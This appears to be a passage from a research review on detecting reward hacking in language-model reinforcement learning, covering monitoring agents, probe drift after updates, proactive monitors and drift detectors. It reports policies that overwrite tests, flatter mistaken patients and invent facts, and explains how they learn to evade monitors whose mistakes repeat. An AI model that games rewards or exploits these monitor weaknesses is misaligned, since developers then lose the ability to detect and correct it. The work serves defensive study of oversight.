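| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
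| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health, reassuring tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

The agent's errors total 120 steps. The format run accounts for 82 of them, though the agent's estimate there was still within the reference range. The fixed monitor missed three of the six exploits. When it was also shown the training reward, it still missed three, and its errors on the others grew.

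One reason for the difference is that a reassuring closing sentence looks suspicious only once it appears in most answers. The fixed monitor also read only 48 rollouts per run and used about a sixteenth as many tokens as the agent, so a fairer comparison is with a general coding agent that used the same language model and slightly more tokens. The coding agent found all six exploits, with errors totalling 198 steps.

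These results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because the policy learned an exploit in every run the agent examined. The agent also worked after training had finished, when it could compare early outputs with later ones in which the exploit was common. During a run, it would have less evidence in the first steps after the exploit appeared.

A planned change to the reward could easily mislead the agent. If a new rubric asks for section headings and the policy follows it, headings that were rare before the change will spread quickly and appear in high-scoring answers. The agent treats this pattern as evidence of exploitation. It does see the rubrics, so a log of the rubric in force at each step might help it recognise that the developers had asked for headings, but nobody has tested this.

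The agent would also need to describe the feature correctly, which it did not always do. A version of the agent with a different language model dated the self-praise exploit in the health run to within one step, but called it a formatting template. Someone relying on that description might dismiss the alarm if the developers had recently changed the formatting rules.

### A planned weight that creates an exploit

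Wong and colleagues studied monitors in three environments. One is the coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests. In another, the model answers patients' questions and earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer. It earns half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with a diagnosis the patient suggested, so it can exploit the reward by agreeing with mistaken patients.

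In the last environment, the model writes short biographies. A detail score counts up to 15 checkable claims, whether true or false. A correctness score measures the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports, and a judge model scores overall quality. The exploit appears when the developers double the weight of the detail score. The table gives the average results on test biographies.

| Score | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with detail doubled |
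|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Sum of the three | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.46 |

With the doubled weight, the policy filled its biographies with invented dates, names and places. A developer might well make the same change partway through a run, since the biographies written under equal weights contain little detail. Wong and colleagues set the weights at the start of each run, so they did not test changing them mid-run.

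Rescoring the biographies under the old reward would not reveal this exploit, because the equal-weight sum is slightly higher for the biographies full of invented facts than for the more accurate ones. But their correctness score is much lower, 0.11 compared with 0.49, so developers who kept the components separate would notice the problem.

### Why accuracy before training is not enough

Wong and colleagues added monitors to the coding runs with either a penalty, which lowers the reward of any rollout the monitor flags, or screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the policy update. The monitors included judge models, which read the outputs, and probes, which are small classifiers that take the policy's internal activations as input.

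A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked as a penalty. The team made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed exploitation at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn, but real monitors tend to repeat theirs, so a policy trained on a monitor's output can learn to evade the monitor and continue the exploitation.

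Four judge models performed similarly in tests before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The policy trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with the weakest.

A planned change can also make a penalty too weak. In the coding environment, an exploit earns 3.5 points and a flagged rollout loses 3. If a monitor is right with probability a, and the policy honestly solves a share s of its tasks, the expected rewards are

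exploiting: 3.5 − 3a

honest: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

For a monitor with 90% accuracy and a policy that solves 35% of its tasks, exploiting earns a reward of 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25. Exploiting earns more once the solve rate s falls below 2(1 − a), where a is the monitor's accuracy. For this monitor, that threshold is 20%. If the curriculum moved to problems the policy solves 10% of the time, the honest reward would fall to 0.5 and the same monitor would no longer deter exploitation. Doubling the bonus for passing without increasing the penalty would have a similar effect. These figures assume that the exploit always works and that the monitor's errors are random.

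Screening did not always prevent exploitation either. Screening with probes avoided the changes that penalties caused in the policy's internal representations, but exploitation still occurred. With judge models, screening worked no better than penalties. Even with perfect labels, it failed in four of ten runs. It removed every rollout that counted as exploitation but kept those in which the policy overwrote the tests and either also solved the problem or still failed, so overwriting continued to spread.

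### When the monitor itself goes out of date

In one of these runs, Wong and colleagues used a very sensitive probe as a penalty, and it appeared to work perfectly. At first the probe flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them false alarms. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the policy never learned the exploit.

The team then tested the probe on responses from other runs, including some that exploited the tests. They fed these responses through the policy as it was before and after training. The probe caught 89% of the exploiting responses with the earlier policy and 48% with the later one. Because the text was the same both times, the drop came from the policy's internal representation of it, which had moved away from the patterns the probe had learned to recognise.

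The alarm rate alone would not have revealed the probe's loss of sensitivity. A fall from 60% to almost zero could mean that the policy had stopped exploiting the reward, that false alarms had become rarer, or that the probe had become less sensitive. In this run, false alarms had become rarer and the probe had become less sensitive. If the policy had found an exploit after step 400, the probe might have missed about half the cases.

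The probe was part of the reward in that run, which may have caused the decline. But ordinary training can also make a probe unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models to detect things such as harmful requests and private information, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models in 12 common ways. The probes did not influence the updates. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

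After fine-tuning, the probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of fine-tuning. In about 14% of cases it fell below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, caused a drop of 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. The frequency of such drops also depended on what the probes detected. It was 57% for probes for private information, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from similar-looking safe ones.

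Most of the lost performance was recoverable. New probes trained on the updated models worked nearly as well as the originals, so the models still represented the relevant information, but in a different form. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without labels. Duan recommends checking probes after any fine-tuning. None of Duan's updates used reinforcement learning, but a planned change to the tasks or the reward also gives the policy something new to learn, so it may change the policy's representations too.

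Developers therefore need to check the monitor itself for drift. They could keep a fixed set of labelled responses, run them through the current policy at regular intervals and after each planned change, and record how many exploits the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. This check takes little computation because the policy doesn't have to generate new responses. With 100 known exploits, a recall of 89% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall to 48% would be obvious.

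Developers could rescore the stored text with a judge model to check whether the provider had changed the judge. The policy's activations don't affect a judge's score for the same text. Rescoring would not show whether the judge can recognise new kinds of output.

### Preparing a monitor before the exploit appears

Developers who train a probe on examples of exploitation from their own run have to wait until the exploit has appeared. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a monitor prepared in advance. Their method, representational effective theory (RET), summarises the model's internal activity up to each token as 128 numbers. They trained each summary both to predict the next token's summary and to indicate, with its first number, whether the model is exploiting the reward.

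Ustaomeroglu and Qu started with GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never exploited the tests in their coding environment. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 example solutions, using an exploit in about half, considering and rejecting one in a quarter, and never mentioning one in the rest. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these solutions through GPT-OSS-20B, trained the monitor on the resulting internal activity, and then froze the monitor.

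The monitor was tested on a later version of the model, which after 360 steps of reinforcement learning used exploits in about half its responses. The monitor played no part in that training. It flagged all 278 exploiting responses in the test set and 14 of the 275 others, a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. Its token-level AUC was 0.995. In ten of the 14 false alarms, the model discussed an exploit in its reasoning but did not use one in its final answer.

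These figures may be somewhat optimistic. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the alarm rule, at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, partly by looking at outputs from the updated model. The test also covered only three exploits, and the model's instructions described and prohibited all three. An exploit that nobody anticipated would be a harder test.

Exploitation is also much rarer early in training than it was in the test set. If 1% of 512 rollouts exploit the reward, the monitor would flag about five real cases and 26 false ones. Developers could still track the share of rollouts flagged, which would rise from 5.1% with no exploitation to about 14.6% once a tenth of the rollouts were exploiting the reward.

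Planned changes to the reward would not affect the monitor directly, because the reward is not one of its inputs. Doubling the bonus for passing would not change its scores until the policy changed. But the alarm rule counts tokens, so it depends on response length. In the example solutions set aside for validation, about 0.26% of the tokens labelled as not exploiting scored above 0.7. At that rate, a response of 2,000 tokens would average about five such tokens and one of 8,000 about 21, although they probably cluster in a few responses. A planned change that lengthened responses could therefore cause more false alarms. Moving from programming to another kind of task might also cause more, since all the training examples were programming problems.

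### Replaying the same responses through later checkpoints

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also checked whether their monitors still worked after longer training. They repeated the reinforcement learning for 720 steps, with three random seeds, using the monitors to discourage exploitation. They then fed the same 553 labelled responses through the resulting models and applied the original alarm rules.

The results depended on how the monitor had influenced training. When its scores had been used to adjust the rewards, RET still flagged nearly all the exploiting responses and raised few false alarms. A simpler linear probe used in the same way also still worked well, so RET's design can't be the only reason for its good result. When the scores had been used directly in the training loss, none of the four types of monitor flagged any responses, even those that clearly contained exploits.

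That total failure was partly a threshold problem. The main RET monitor still had a token-level AUC of at least 0.992, so it still scored exploiting tokens above honest ones, but all its scores had fallen too low to trigger an alarm. A new threshold might have fixed it, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this. A drift check should record the AUC as well as the share of known exploits that the monitor catches. If that share falls while the AUC stays high, the threshold is the likely problem, but if both fall, the monitor probably needs realignment or retraining.

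Wong and colleagues also used a replay to test their declining probe. Both tests kept the text the same, which isolates changes in the policy's internal representations. But the tests used different models, exploits and probes, so their different results can't show which kind of monitor lasts longer. The fall from 89% to 48% also comes from a single run.

A good replay result doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch new exploits the current policy would produce. One of Wong and colleagues' biography probes caught 68% of the exploiting responses in its dataset, but only about 30% of those that appeared when exploitation took hold during training. The first RET test is better evidence on this point because the updated model wrote the responses itself, although the test covered only one update. Developers need both replays to check whether the monitor has drifted and labelled samples of recent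 rollouts to check whether it catches the current policy's exploits.

### Drift detectors under a changing reward

No published experiment appears to use DDM, ADWIN or a context-aware test to monitor for exploitation while the reward is changing. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found none, but it did not cover papers that describe their methods as cumulative sums or change-point detection.

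In the closest experiment, reported in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes. One saw the colour of a target landmark and sent a message, and the other used the message to move towards the target. In one set of runs, the reward function changed after 20,000 episodes, so that the landmark farthest from the original target became the new target.

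Their detector averages the rewards of the last eight episodes, then tracks how quickly that average is moving:

Vₑ = β(R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vₑ₋₁

Here R̄ₑ is the average after episode e, and β, set to 2/3, controls how much weight the latest change gets. The KSWIN detector then compares two windows of data to test whether recent values of V differ from earlier ones. The table shows averages over three runs for the method and two simpler versions of it.

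| Input to KSWIN | Episodes from the change to the first alarm | Alarms before the change | Alarms after the first correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the average (full method) | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| The average itself | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | 0 |

Using the average itself does no better than chance, even though it had the shortest delay. It raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before the change, so even random alarms would have come about 67 episodes after it. The full method raised one about every 1,870 episodes before the change, and its average delay after the change was 251 episodes over three runs. Random alarms at that rate would have an average delay that short only about 1% of the time, so the full method probably did respond to the new reward.

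The two simpler versions fail for reasons that would also matter in a language-model run. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, so they tend to move together, which makes chance movements look like real changes. Raw rewards avoid this problem but are noisy. KSWIN, with these settings, would raise an alarm only if the recent values barely overlapped with the earlier ones.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva wanted the agents to notice the new reward, so they counted an alarm after the reward changed as a success, as most drift benchmarks do. Their experiment has only a planned change, and the studies of CHERRL, the coding probes and RET have only exploitation, so none tests the cell of the two-by-two design that has both.

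At least one exploitation detector could still work after a planned change to the grader. The original version of *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* describes using cryptographic checksums to detect reward tampering. If the checksum covers the grader's code, any edit to that code will change it, but the developers can calculate the new checksum in advance. An alarm for any other value would then still indicate an unplanned change.

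The missing experiment could use existing environments, since the code for CHERRL and for Wong and colleagues' three environments is public. Researchers could start two sets of biography runs with equal weights, then partway through, at the same step, double the weight of detail in one set and the weight of correctness in the other. The planned changes would be the same size, but probably only the first would lead the policy to exploit the reward by inventing facts. A monitor that could tell the two sets apart would be responding to the exploitation and not just to the new weights.
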